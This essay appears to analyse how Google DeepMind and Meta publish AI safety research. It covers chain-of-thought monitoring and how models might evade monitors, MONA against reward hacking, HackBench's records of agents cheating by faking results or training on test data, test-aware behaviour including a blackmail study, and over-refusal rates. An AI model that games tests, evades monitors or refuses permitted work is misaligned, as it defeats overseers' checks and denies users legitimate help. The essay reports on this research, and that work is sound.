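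The developer guards against misuse by testing whether a model has dangerous abilities and adding safeguards if it does. A red team, whose members play the attacker, then tries to get past the safeguards. The team might receive full details of them, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker could put in. The developer guards against misalignment by trying to train the model well, but also by monitoring it and limiting its permissions, as it would for an employee who might be hostile.

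The paper's extended abstract and introduction state no policy on publishing research. The authors come closest when they express hope that the paper will help developers agree on standards and that other researchers will join the work. They also point out that an attacker blocked by one company's safeguards can switch to a less secure model. They use this to argue for better governance, but it is also a good reason to share safeguards with competitors, which the team has mostly not done in public.

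Few people read the plan after it was published. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shah for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, was surprised by the lack of interest, since Google DeepMind may be the company most likely to build AGI. Shah, who stressed that he was speaking for himself, not Google, said that ideas in this field spread largely by word of mouth. He said his team hears and passes on less this way because it has historically worked in London, while much of the field is in the San Francisco Bay Area.

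### What the team released and what it kept

In their July 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar cover nearly two years of work, which falls into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What outsiders get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published research | Papers on monitoring models' written reasoning, on preventing cheating in training, and on testing for sabotage | Methods and results |
| Released tools | Gemma Scope 2; the common scale for AI benchmarks, which now powers an index that Epoch AI runs | Something to use directly |
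| Unpublished research in progress | Most of the experimental work on debate | A talk on the approach and the motivation for it |
| Unpublished safeguards | Most of the team's contribution to preventing misuse | A few papers, including one on probes |

The team also advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in the same period, so a count of Google DeepMind's own papers may miss some of the research it helped make public.

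The summary is partly a recruitment notice, so the team had a reason to lead with successes, but they also report several disappointments. Their most realistic tests for scheming use situations from actual deployment, but they guess that even these would probably miss a very competent schemer. Another of their papers explains why it is hard to tell whether a tool for detecting deception in AI works.

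The team published a finding that Gemini may behave worse when it suspects a test, in this case because it thought the test was measuring its strategic ability. In Anthropic's blackmail study, by contrast, Claude behaved better when it suspected a test. Google DeepMind's paper review evidently allows some unflattering results about Gemini to be published. But this finding does not rank Gemini below a competitor, and the anonymous employee accused managers of stopping comparisons of that kind.

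### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Shah and Farquhar say that a couple of years ago, the prevailing view was that this text often misrepresents how a model reached its answer and is therefore useless for monitoring. The team thought such misrepresentation was mainly a problem on easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down.

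Their argument depends on the structure of Transformers, in which information moves up through a stack of layers. A later layer can pass information back to an earlier one only by producing a piece of text, which the model then reads. A model with $L$ layers can therefore take only about $L$ steps in a row before it has to write something. If it writes $N$ pieces of text, it can take roughly $N \times L$ steps, but some of the intermediate results have to go through the text. Shah uses the term "opaque serial depth" for the number of steps a model can take without writing. A complicated, harmful plan would need more steps than that, so part of it should appear in the text.

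A monitor must also be able to understand that writing. Shah expects this to remain possible for some time, because models first learn to reason from human text, and later training changes them much less. His median guess was that monitoring would stay useful for another four or five years, though he admitted nobody can prove models won't gradually start reasoning in a language only they understand.

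The team published experiments in which models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks that required written reasoning. It also developed a way to measure opaque serial depth in new kinds of model, and studied the transparency of DiffusionGemma, which generates text by diffusion, unlike most language models.

This research would have done much less good if it had stayed inside Google. The company could decide privately to keep Gemini's reasoning readable, but another developer could still build a model that does most of its reasoning in a form people can't read. Shah told Wiblin that he would prefer an industry-wide standard to a limit that one company imposes on itself. He and Farquhar think their work helped create a tentative consensus that readable reasoning is worth preserving. They are judging their own influence, and other organisations co-wrote the main position paper, so it is hard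 to tell how much of the credit is theirs.

### A training method against cheating

Another of the team's papers describes a way to discourage some kinds of reward hacking even when nobody can detect them. Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then write the program. It could write tests that are too easy and then submit bad code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because it judges each action by the rewards that come afterwards as well. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step, the action at step $t$ gets credit for

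$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

The reward for passing the tests therefore also strengthens the earlier decision to make them easy.

The team's method, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), removes the later rewards from this sum. Instead, an overseer looks at the tests on their own and predicts how useful they will be. The model learns to write tests from that prediction alone, so it gains nothing by making them easy for its own code to pass.

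The drawback is that a model also loses its reward for brilliant ideas that the overseer doesn't recognise. If people had approved or rejected each move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, they would have marked down some of its best moves. Shah thinks the model can reduce this loss by explaining its plan to the overseer. He said that the basic idea is very old, and that the paper's contribution is to show that it works with existing language models.

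Any developer that trains models in this way can try MONA. Shah also speculated that it might make current models more capable, because feedback on each step identifies more precisely what a model did well, though people would have to supply far more feedback. Google DeepMind published the method even though a product manager could reasonably see commercial value in it, as with RLHF.

### Negative results on sparse autoencoders

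In August 2024 the team's interpretability research centred on sparse autoencoders. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, which are hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts such a list, $x$, into a much longer list, $f$, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild the original. In a common version,

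$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1), \qquad \hat{x}=W_2f+b_2$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt list. Training adjusts $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ to make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The first part penalises errors in rebuilding $x$. The second penalises using many entries of $f$ at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers hope that each entry of $f$ will then correspond to an idea a person can recognise.

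A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into a list of features. Even if the list is accurate, it improves safety only if people can use it, for example to catch a misaligned model. The team tested sparse autoencoders on several practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of its interpretability effort to other topics. It now starts from a problem it wants to solve and measures progress on a proxy task, a test that stands in for that problem.

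Publishing the failure let other researchers reconsider how much time to put into sparse autoencoders, and Shah and Farquhar believe that it significantly influenced interpretability research outside the company. The result is also useful evidence about Anthropic's claim to be spreading safety practices, since Anthropic counts sparse autoencoders among its widely used methods. A method can be widely used without being much use in practice, and Google DeepMind, which had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, found that they mostly didn't help with the tasks it tried.

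The team has not entirely abandoned sparse autoencoders. Its later release, Gemma Scope 2, includes a set of them for Gemma 3, so sceptics can run their own tests. The negative results were awkward for a research programme but not for a product, so Google's reviewers had little commercial reason to object to them.

### Probes in Gemini

A probe is a much simpler way to use a model's internal activity. It takes a list of numbers from inside the model, $h$, and estimates how likely it is that, for example, a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind uses one formula:

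$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Engineers collect examples of harmful and harmless requests and use them to fit the weights $w$ and the number $b$. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The model has already computed $h$ to answer the user, so the probe adds very little computation, whereas a separate AI filter has to read the whole conversation again.

The team worked on probes and helped build them into Gemini's defences against misuse. Probes take little compute to run, but Shah and Farquhar describe adding them as quite a complex change because it affects many parts of the software that runs the model. They credit Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out what the company will do about dangerous capabilities, with getting the work started well before anyone needed it.

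The team published some of what it had learned in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, one of the few exceptions to its general silence on safeguards. Other developers can use the paper to build probes for their own models, and academics can try the method on open-weight models. Nobody outside Google can use it to check how well Gemini's probes work, because that would require access to the probes and Gemini's weights.

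Publishing the general design but withholding the exact score at which Gemini blocks a request seems sensible, because the design helps other developers more than it helps attackers, while the score would mostly help attackers. Anthropic has made a similar choice with its classifiers.

### From papers to production

Shah and Farquhar write that AI development is now "fully in the midgame", and that their team has changed its priorities accordingly. The team used to avoid Gemini's everyday safety problems, which took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now thinks progress on Gemini may carry over to the models that will greatly speed up AI research, because current models may be similar enough to them. Deep Alignment, a newer part of the team, chooses projects on this basis and works with the Gemini engineers to put them into the product.

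Shah told Wiblin that such work is slow because Google has to produce one set of weights that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, answering quickly and speaking many languages. A change that makes the model safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something unrelated, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time, and each needs a lot of checking. Shah said his team now needs people who will do the obvious thing and get it working more than it needs people who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it.

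A person who spends a year checking that a safeguard does not damage Gemini may have little to publish. The work can also depend on training data and software that Google keeps private, so outsiders may be unable to repeat even a published result.

But working on Gemini also lets the team write about things no university could study. The team has published an analysis of how the later stages of training affect Gemini's safety, and another of why simple methods of filtering training examples fail. Other developers probably face the same problems.

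Some of the unpublished work may be unfinished. Shah said the company may rely on a test whose details are still changing. If the team reported every detail at that stage, it would have to explain after each change why the new results were not comparable with the old ones. This is a reasonable justification for a delay of some months, but outsiders can't tell how often it is the real reason.

Shah thinks that details of this kind belong in papers, and that the safety report on each new model mainly records a decision that the model is safe to release. Wiblin objected that people read the report because a new model excites them, but don't read papers. Shah replied that he had asked policy specialists what they used the reports for. Some said they valued the details of the company's tests, but they usually had not heard of the paper that described the same tests more fully, so he doubted the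 details mattered to them. More likely, they didn't know where to look. Shah said technical readers did find the papers useful, because they could build on them.

### Shah's case against firm commitments

Shah uses "commitment" to mean a company's public promise to keep doing something even if it later changes its mind. He objects to commitments partly because the best course of action keeps changing. Two or three years before the interview, many people wanted developers to train models on more writing about alignment so that the models could help with alignment research. Opinion has since moved towards removing such writing from the training data. A model trained on a lot of writing about malicious AI might learn to behave that way. It might also learn in detail how its developer plans to control it, which would help it evade those controls if it were misaligned. A company that had promised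 to include the material would now have to break its promise or do something it thought harmful.

The same example raises a problem for publishing, because developers train models on internet text, which can include papers about safeguards. Shah suggested filtering the training data rather than withholding the papers. Filtering is a good remedy for a developer's own models if it also catches blog posts and forum threads that repeat a paper's contents, but Google can't make other developers do it. The team has still published a roadmap for control research, which aims to limit the harm a misaligned model could do, so it presumably considers the benefit to other developers worth some risk.

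Shah's other objection is that commitments don't work. He pointed to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework, whose first version repeatedly used the word "commit". Anthropic later softened the language. Shah thought the change was an improvement and the strong wording had been the mistake, but he also thought it showed that the company had never really bound itself. After the interview, Anthropic issued a third version that mostly dropped the word.

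Shah said Google is "very paranoid" about anything it says it will do. Critics called its first Frontier Safety Framework weak because it did not contain the word "commit", but he thought the framework gave the public a more accurate picture of what would happen. He said this was one respect where he trusted Google more than Anthropic or OpenAI. The same caution may explain why Google has no public rule on research comparable to Anthropic's.

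Wiblin gave several reasons for wanting commitments anyway. A company may want to protect itself against future temptation, or to tell other companies what it will do so that they can coordinate. Campaigners also need something more specific to ask for than that a company do whatever turns out to be right. Shah may trust his colleagues to act reasonably when the time comes, but people outside Google don't know them.

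Wiblin also suggested that some promises are broad enough that new research wouldn't make them outdated, such as a promise to give access to any auditor who meets reasonable requirements. Shah agreed that these were better, but still worried that tests of whether a model can help make chemical or biological weapons produce dangerous information, and that many auditors would protect it less well than Google would. He said companies might also need to stop their algorithmic advances from leaking, though he was fairly uncertain about that.

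Shah's argument that research changes is convincing against promises about a particular safety method. It is much weaker against a promise to report something, such as a yearly count of delayed safety papers, because discoveries about alignment are unlikely to make such reporting harmful. He is right that companies can break promises, but when Anthropic weakened its policy, people noticed because they could compare the old text with the new one. A company that has promised nothing can change its practice without outsiders knowing.

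Shah would rather have outside auditors than commitments, because he thinks safety depends on details that no rule written in advance can capture. The auditors would spend a long time learning how a company works and then publish their findings, probably with some parts removed. Wiblin compared this to central banks' supervision of commercial banks, and Shah said it was almost exactly the model he would want. Failing that, he favours scorecards. His favourite is AI Lab Watch, on which one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, rates companies after reading their safety documents closely.

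An auditor with enough access could examine the papers a company had refused to publish and find out why, which anonymous complaints about Google DeepMind have left unclear. But the company would first have to grant that access, and Shah was not sure that this was achievable in the current political climate. His team could not insist on it. He described its role as advisory, so if it opposed releasing a model and Pichai disagreed, Pichai's decision would stand.

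Wiblin's last objection was that outsiders have to predict how a company will behave when its models are dangerous, and can only go by how open it is now. Shah answered that he would refuse requests to spend resources just to signal loyalty to people worried about existential risk. He wants them to judge companies on work that matters for safety, such as running the right tests, reporting the results to governments and researching future problems. That is a better standard if outsiders can apply it, but while much of the research is public, they usually can't see what a company tells a government.

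### The 2026 reorganisation

Because Shah prefers good judgement to written rules, it matters more who is in charge. Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, replaced Hassabis in August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would focus on the wider questions AGI raises and continue to advise on models and research. Jeff Dean, who had reportedly told researchers in 2023 to hold back papers until the work was in a product, left to start an independent public benefit corporation.

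Google DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quotes an engineer who said many people were upset at losing some of the laboratory's separation from its parent company. A Google spokesperson replied that Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy". That could include the freedom to decide what to publish, but the statement Nolan reports doesn't specify this. The safety team had also lost Alex Turner, a core contributor to the 2025 plan, who resigned in June over Google's deal to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

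Later in August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move a different group, its AI responsibility team of about 90 people, from Google DeepMind to the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team's work included testing models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically, according to *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, an account of the Journal's story by the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech.

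DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes concern inside the company that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech adds that staff feared losing access to the work of Gemini's developers, without which they might not know what questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused. Google said it was bringing its responsibility teams closer together so they could do more to inform the safety of its models.

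Google had made nearly the opposite argument in April 2024, when it said in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The people may not be the same, but if being close to the models helped such teams in 2024, moving away from the models probably has a drawback.

Leaving Google DeepMind could in principle make the responsibility team more independent, because its managers would no longer answer to the executive in charge of Gemini. But a lobbying division has its own interest in the results. A legislator who wanted to regulate chatbots could use a study finding that they harm some users' mental health, and the team's new colleagues would have to deal with that legislator.

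## Open science at Meta's FAIR laboratory

Publishing was part of a researcher's job at FAIR. Yann LeCun, who co-founded the laboratory, said of publishing, "not just a possibility, it's a requirement". Google also let its researchers publish in those years, but LeCun's rule went further than that, and further than anything Anthropic has promised about publishing its safety work.

In *Facebook's AI director explained why some of the world's brightest minds might*, Shead reports LeCun's account of how he recruited people. Apple did not let its staff discuss their research at the time, and LeCun thought such secrecy would ruin a scientist's career, which depends on influencing other scientists. Secrecy evidently made hiring harder. Apple still hired Russ Salakhutdinov, a leading AI researcher, though he kept his university post.

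Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research until 2025, put more weight on progress. She told Carnegie Mellon University, where she had studied, that science advances more quickly when people share knowledge. In Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023), she traced ten years of work on recognising objects in images, from AlexNet to FAIR's Segment Anything. AlexNet came from the University of Toronto, and FAIR could build on it because its inventors had published it. This history is a reasonable example of how much an open laboratory takes from other people's papers, though it doesn't prove that FAIR would have been slower if it had worked in private.

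Pineau also wrote that for every breakthrough, FAIR had explored hundreds of ideas that didn't work. Most of those probably never became papers, even though FAIR required publication. In safety research, a published failure can stop other people from relying on a method, as Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders may have done.

Meta also risked less revenue by being open than a company that sells AI models would. It makes nearly all its money from advertising, so a competitor that copied FAIR's translation methods was unlikely to take many of Meta's customers.

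### Safety under the open-science rule

FAIR's reasons for openness applied to research in general. The laboratory seems to have had no separate rule for safety research, and had little need for one while it expected researchers to publish everything.

Pineau wrote that sharing papers, code, models and guides to responsible use helped FAIR set high standards, which directly helped Meta build safer, more robust and fairer AI. This is plausible, because people take more care with code that strangers will run, and some of those strangers will report faults. But her essay gives no example of a fault that outsiders found, so it's hard to tell how large the benefit was.

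She did accept exceptions, telling Computer Weekly that a developer should make a model open when there are safeguards to keep it from causing undue risk. After a risk analysis, FAIR released its Chameleon model without its ability to generate images, because it thought the safety measures were not mature enough. FAIR also published its research on a voice model that needs only a few seconds of a person's recorded speech, but withheld the model itself so that other researchers could learn how it worked without fraudsters being able to simply download it.

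LeCun went further and argued that secrecy was the main danger. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". On this view, a company makes the world safer by giving its technology away. The argument is stronger for model weights than for papers, because a small company that reads how to train a frontier model still can't afford to train one.

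LeCun was much less worried about losing control of AI. When an OpenAI researcher wrote about the need to control extremely intelligent systems, LeCun replied in May 2024 that researchers first needed the beginning of a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat, according to *Meta's star AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to leave for own startup*. He may be right that language models understand the physical world poorly, but a model can be dangerous without that understanding, as Mythos's working exploits for Firefox show.

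His opinions did not bind everyone at FAIR, but some of the lab's safety work fits them. For example, Meta released FAIR's Video Seal as one of nine projects that it presented as open, reproducible science. Video Seal adds a watermark to a video, which can help people trace its source. The release included code and a demonstration, so other companies could use it. Video Seal is useful against some kinds of deception by people, but it does not address whether an AI system pursues what its developers intend.

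### The additional review

In the autumn of 2025, The Information reported that FAIR's research now had to go through an additional review before publication. Two people told the outlet about the review, and six people said some researchers saw it as a restriction on their freedom to share work outside Meta. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* attributes the news of the review to all six, which makes the review sound better confirmed than it was.

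The Information also reported that Meta had been pushing FAIR to contribute to its products and spend less time sharing research, which can help competitors. FAIR had always had some connection with products. Pineau praised the flow of ideas between its researchers and Meta's product teams in 2023, and Meta's research page says FAIR's work will accelerate the potential of future products. But Pineau had justified her exceptions by the harm a model might do. Withholding a paper because a competitor could use it is a different and potentially much broader exception, since almost any good paper on language models helps a competitor.

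According to heise online's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented researchers from publishing and described research as one of the main pillars of Meta Superintelligence Labs. This doesn't contradict the report of an additional review, since a review can delay or weaken a paper without stopping it. Google's replies about its own stricter review didn't rule out such delays or weakening either.

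Meta does not appear to have published the rules, so outsiders can't tell who carries out the review, how long it takes or whether it differs for safety papers. The report is good evidence that FAIR's researchers had lost some freedom, but it gives little indication of how much research was kept from the public.

### LeCun's departure

The changes bothered LeCun so much that in September 2025 he talked to colleagues about possibly resigning as FAIR's chief scientist, two people told The Information. The Decoder reports that he was partly reacting to Meta's decision to make Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, chief scientist of the whole superintelligence division.

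On 19 November LeCun told staff that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). His own explanations for leaving were mostly about things other than the publication review.

He gave the Financial Times several reasons, which The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises:

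- Alexandr Wang, who had technically become his boss, had no experience of research. "You don't tell a researcher what to do," LeCun said.
- The people Meta had recently hired believed entirely in large language models, which LeCun considers a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He thought many at Meta would have liked him to stop saying so.
- Product teams had passed over FAIR's new ideas in favour of safe and proven ones.

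He said that staying had become "politically difficult". The Decoder's summary doesn't mention the publication review.

LeCun sounded calmer in an interview with MIT Technology Review, where he said that FAIR had been extremely successful at research but that Meta had done less well at turning the results into products. He called the closure of FAIR's robotics group a strategic mistake, but said he had no reason to be upset and that Meta could be the first customer of his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. According to Bloomberg's source, Meta was also planning a partnership with the company, so LeCun had a business reason to speak politely about Meta.

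In the same interview, he called it a strategic mistake for American AI companies to become less transparent as competition increased. He said OpenAI had gone from very open to very closed, Anthropic had always been closed, and Google had been somewhat open. He said only that we would see about Meta. He was also promoting a company that favours open-source AI, which he said many investors liked.

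LeCun predicted that progress in AI would slow down because the big companies were becoming less open. He regrets that effect, while Anthropic hoped its rule on capabilities research would produce it. They disagree more about whether faster progress is good than about whether openness speeds it up.

The review was probably only one of LeCun's grievances. He had said that a scientist who can't discuss his work has no career, so he very likely cared about the review. But he had also lost authority and disagreed with the company about which research was worth doing, and a permissive publication policy would not have fixed either problem.

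FAIR's difficulties also began before the review. Pineau left in the spring of 2025, and heise online found her reasons unclear. Several former employees told Fortune (2025) earlier that year that FAIR was "dying a slow death" while Meta prioritized commercial AI teams. In October, Meta announced cuts of about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR, according to PYMNTS's *LeCun's Exit Deals a Blow to Meta's AI Ambitions Amid Cost Pressures*. If FAIR now publishes fewer papers, a smaller staff could explain much of the drop.

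### Fewer unsafe answers and fewer refusals

Meta's researchers kept publishing safety work after the reported change. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), dated a few weeks later on 10 October, describes a way to make a chatbot safer without making it refuse more harmless requests. The paper lists Meta Superintelligence Labs and Johns Hopkins University but not FAIR, although Jason Weston, one of the paper's senior researchers, works at FAIR.

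Zhang and colleagues trained two models to work together instead of using a separate filter that blocks every unsafe answer, including long, useful answers with one risky passage. A conversation model answers the user, and a feedback model checks whether the answer is unsafe or refuses for no good reason. If the answer has either problem, the feedback model writes advice and the conversation model tries again.

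The conversation model gets a reward $R$ of 1 for an answer that is safe and doesn't refuse needlessly, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's main reward is the improvement that its advice produces:

$$R_{\text{improvement}} = R(\text{revised answer}) - R(\text{previous answer})$$

The feedback model gets a reward of 1 for advice that fixes a bad answer, 0 for advice that changes nothing, and −1 for advice that spoils a good answer. It gets this reward only if it also judged the previous answer correctly. The researchers found that without this condition, its judgements became less accurate during training.

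Unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on requests designed to trick models, and needless refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers also tried giving the conversation model a standard sentence based on the correct verdict for each answer, but this worked less well than the trained feedback. The detail of the advice therefore seems to matter, especially for getting a model to answer something it has refused.

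These are large improvements, but an AI judge decided which answers counted as unsafe during training, so the models could have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The paper also says that filters, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, can only increase refusals. That is true, but Anthropic measured a very small increase, so a good filter may not need replacing.

The method deals with what a chatbot says to its users and does not test whether a model has hidden goals. In Anthropic's terms, it is alignment capabilities work, like RLHF. Any developer that trains its own models could try it. It would also make a product more pleasant to use, so Meta had the same commercial reason to withhold it that Google DeepMind had to withhold MONA.

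### An argument for keeping people involved

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) deals more directly with the dangers of very capable AI. Weston and Foerster both worked at FAIR, and their position paper came out in December, after the reported review change.

Weston and Foerster argue that developers should build AI that is good at doing research together with people, which they call co-improvement, rather than try to build AI that improves itself with no people involved. Researchers could then notice mistakes and steer the work at each step, including work on safety. Weston and Foerster think this would also be faster, because people and AI systems are currently good at different things.

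This argument weakens when people stop being useful. Weston and Foerster expect AI to eventually surpass humans at everything, and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. Their plan changes how the world gets to such a system and might leave people better prepared for it. But once human researchers only slow the work down, a company in a race will want to remove them, and the argument from speed will support doing so.

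Weston and Foerster also suggest that many present harms arise because models are not capable enough. They write that users can trick a model into breaking its rules because it doesn't detect the trick. If they are right, much capabilities research is also safety research. This may be true of some failures, but they accept that greater capability can also bring greater harm, as Mythos's hacking ability suggests.

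The paper's short passage on openness is the closest thing to a recent FAIR statement about publishing and safety. In it, Weston and Foerster note that several industrial laboratories are moving away from open research. Quoting earlier work, they say that fear of misuse should not become an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is "corporate competitiveness". But they accept "managed openness" where it is necessary to prevent harm to society.

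That is close to the position Pineau took. It also reads like a criticism of the reason The Information had reported for Meta's own change, though Weston and Foerster don't name any company. The passage passed Meta's review, which is modest evidence that the review does not suppress such criticism.

### A test for spotting cheating

In June 2026, Axios reported in *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* that Sanmi Koyejo, a co-founder of the AI security company Virtue AI, would join Meta and report to Rob Fergus, who was running FAIR by then. The clearest example of safety work from FAIR since that report is *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 30 October 2026), which FAIR researchers wrote with people from three American universities.

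Part of the paper presents HackBench, which tests whether an AI model can catch another one cheating at research. The researchers collected records of AI agents working on 13 machine-learning tasks, such as training a model to reach the best possible score. An agent can cheat, for example, by writing a false results file or by training on the test questions. The monitoring model reads the whole record and has to name the exact commands used to cheat.

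This is hard because there is so little to find. The typical record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, and only one of those commands is a cheat. The researchers score each answer with a measure called $F_1$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of commands named by the monitor that were cheating. Recall, $R$, is the share of cheating commands that the monitor named. If a record contains one cheat and the monitor names four commands including that one, then $P$ is 0.25, $R$ is 1 and $F_1$ is 0.4, so a monitor can't get a good score by naming every command.

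Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of about 65 out of 100, and Meta's Muse Wonder came second with about 61. Li and colleagues conclude that every model missed some of the cheating. FAIR therefore published a comparison in which a competitor's model beat Meta's, and an anonymous employee accused Google DeepMind's managers of stopping that kind of result. But second place is not very embarrassing, so the paper is fairly weak evidence of Meta's openness.

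HackBench has two main limitations. First, only 41 of its 169 records contain cheating that happened naturally. For the other 128, an AI model inserted cheating into real records and edited the later output to match. The researchers did this partly because agents rarely cheated when their instructions clearly prohibited it. Second, every record contains some cheating, so the scores don't show how often a monitor would accuse an agent that had done nothing wrong.

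Reward hacking is more closely related to alignment than watermarks or refusals are, because it led to wider misbehaviour when it occurred during training in Anthropic's experiments. HackBench measures how well a monitor detects reward hacking, but doesn't explain or prevent it.

FAIR has put the dataset online, so outsiders can test other monitors on it without Meta's help. This carries some risk, because Rohin Shah's worry about models learning from published safety research also applies to labelled examples of cheating. But a developer can keep one known dataset out of its training data much more easily than it can remove every discussion of a paper.

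### Safety and capabilities in one paper

The same paper contains a good deal of capabilities research. Li and colleagues had Muse Spark, Meta's main language model, create tests for AI research agents, and they varied how much help it got from people. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the test Muse Spark made alone, which was too easy to be useful. When people gave Muse Spark detailed instructions and selected sources for a test about peer review, Claude scored 65.9. A one-sentence instruction helped much less, and Claude scored 83.1 on the resulting test.

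The comparison with no help is rough because it uses a single run, in which Muse Spark also chose its own subject. The difference between brief and detailed instructions is better evidence for Weston and Foerster's claim that people still improve AI research, at least when they know precisely what they want. But Li and colleagues expect this to change as models improve, which would remove the practical reason for keeping people involved and leave only the safety reason.

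Other parts of the paper describe ways to train research agents to work better with people and write better. Anthropic would probably class much of this as capabilities research and generally would not publish it. FAIR published it all in one paper because it considers an agent that works well with people both safer and more useful. FAIR's recent practice therefore still looks more open than Anthropic's rule, even if the additional review has stopped some work from being published.

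### FAIR's name and Meta's wider research

Meta still talks about open science. In a press release of 26 November 2026, the company called it critical to medical research and said it had expanded its academic partnerships, giving researchers money and access to its models. That claim is narrower than Pineau's, which covered all of FAIR's work.

FAIR's name is also becoming a less reliable way to identify Meta's research. Meta's *Solving Open Research Problems Together* (2026), published under the name Meta AI Research, announced six mathematics papers that mathematicians had written with Muse Spark's help. Zhang and colleagues' paper on refusals carried the name of the larger division. Someone who counted only papers signed by FAIR would miss both, and could mistake a change of name for an effect of the review. A better test would compare how long papers took to get approval before and after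 the autumn of 2025, and how many never got it, but only Meta has those figures.

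## Meta's models and safety tools, from Llama to Muse Spark

Since February 2023 Meta has also let people download the weights of its Llama language models, and Mark Zuckerberg has defended this as good for both safety and business. He calls it open source, but many people dispute the term, as Nolan (2025) notes in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. "Open weights" is more accurate because Meta kept Llama's training data private and its licence restricted some uses.

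### The safety argument of 2024

In July 2024, alongside the Llama 3.1 models, Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He wrote that open source AI "will be safer than the alternatives", and argued this separately for accidents and for deliberate misuse.

On accidents, he argued that many people can examine an open model and find its faults, as they do with open-source software. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can read and repair a model's weights line by line as a programmer can with code. Outsiders can still run experiments such as Anthropic's circuit tracing on an open model, but not on a closed one. Llama has therefore helped safety research, though that doesn't make it safer than a closed model.

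On misuse, Zuckerberg thought that because models learn from information already on the internet, people should ask how much harm a model adds to what a search engine makes possible. That was a reasonable test for the models of 2024, but stronger models can fail it. Mythos found software flaws that nobody had known about, so no search engine could have supplied them.

He also expected large institutions to keep small-scale criminals in check, because if everyone has similar models, governments and big companies can run them on far more computers than a criminal can. This works only if defenders can act on what their models find. The open-source maintainers who are behind on Anthropic's bug reports would not get more time from more computing power.

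His last argument was that closing American models would not keep them from China, which is good at espionage, and would mainly put the US and its allies at a disadvantage. He may be right about espionage, but a public release also gives the weights to everyone else, including people who could never have stolen them.

Zuckerberg said releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to their models. But he also said on a podcast that year that open-sourcing a model might not be safe if AI's capabilities changed significantly.

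### The 2025 letter on superintelligence

Zuckerberg returned to that exception on 30 July 2025 in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves slowly and that superintelligence was now in sight. He thought Meta should share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible, but that the technology would raise new safety concerns, so the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

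This is one clause in a letter mostly about personal assistants. Zuckerberg did not say which risks would keep a model closed, how Meta would measure them or who would decide. Nolan read the clause as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. That was a good guess, although the clause was vague enough to fit almost anything Meta did next. A few months later, FAIR's researchers reportedly faced an additional paper review.

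### What Meta released in 2026

On 8 April 2026 Meta Superintelligence Labs launched its first model, Muse Spark, which was closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier open-source strategy. Zuckerberg said on Threads that the Muse family would also include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). *Life After Llama* reports that the closed release worried developers who had built projects on Llama.

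Four months later, Meta campaigned for open weights again. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,000 words. Meta also promised to release the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", as Ars Technica reported in *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It released them more than nine weeks later, after launching two newer closed models in the meantime.

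| 2026 | Model | How people can get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Through Meta's own products; closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Weights, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
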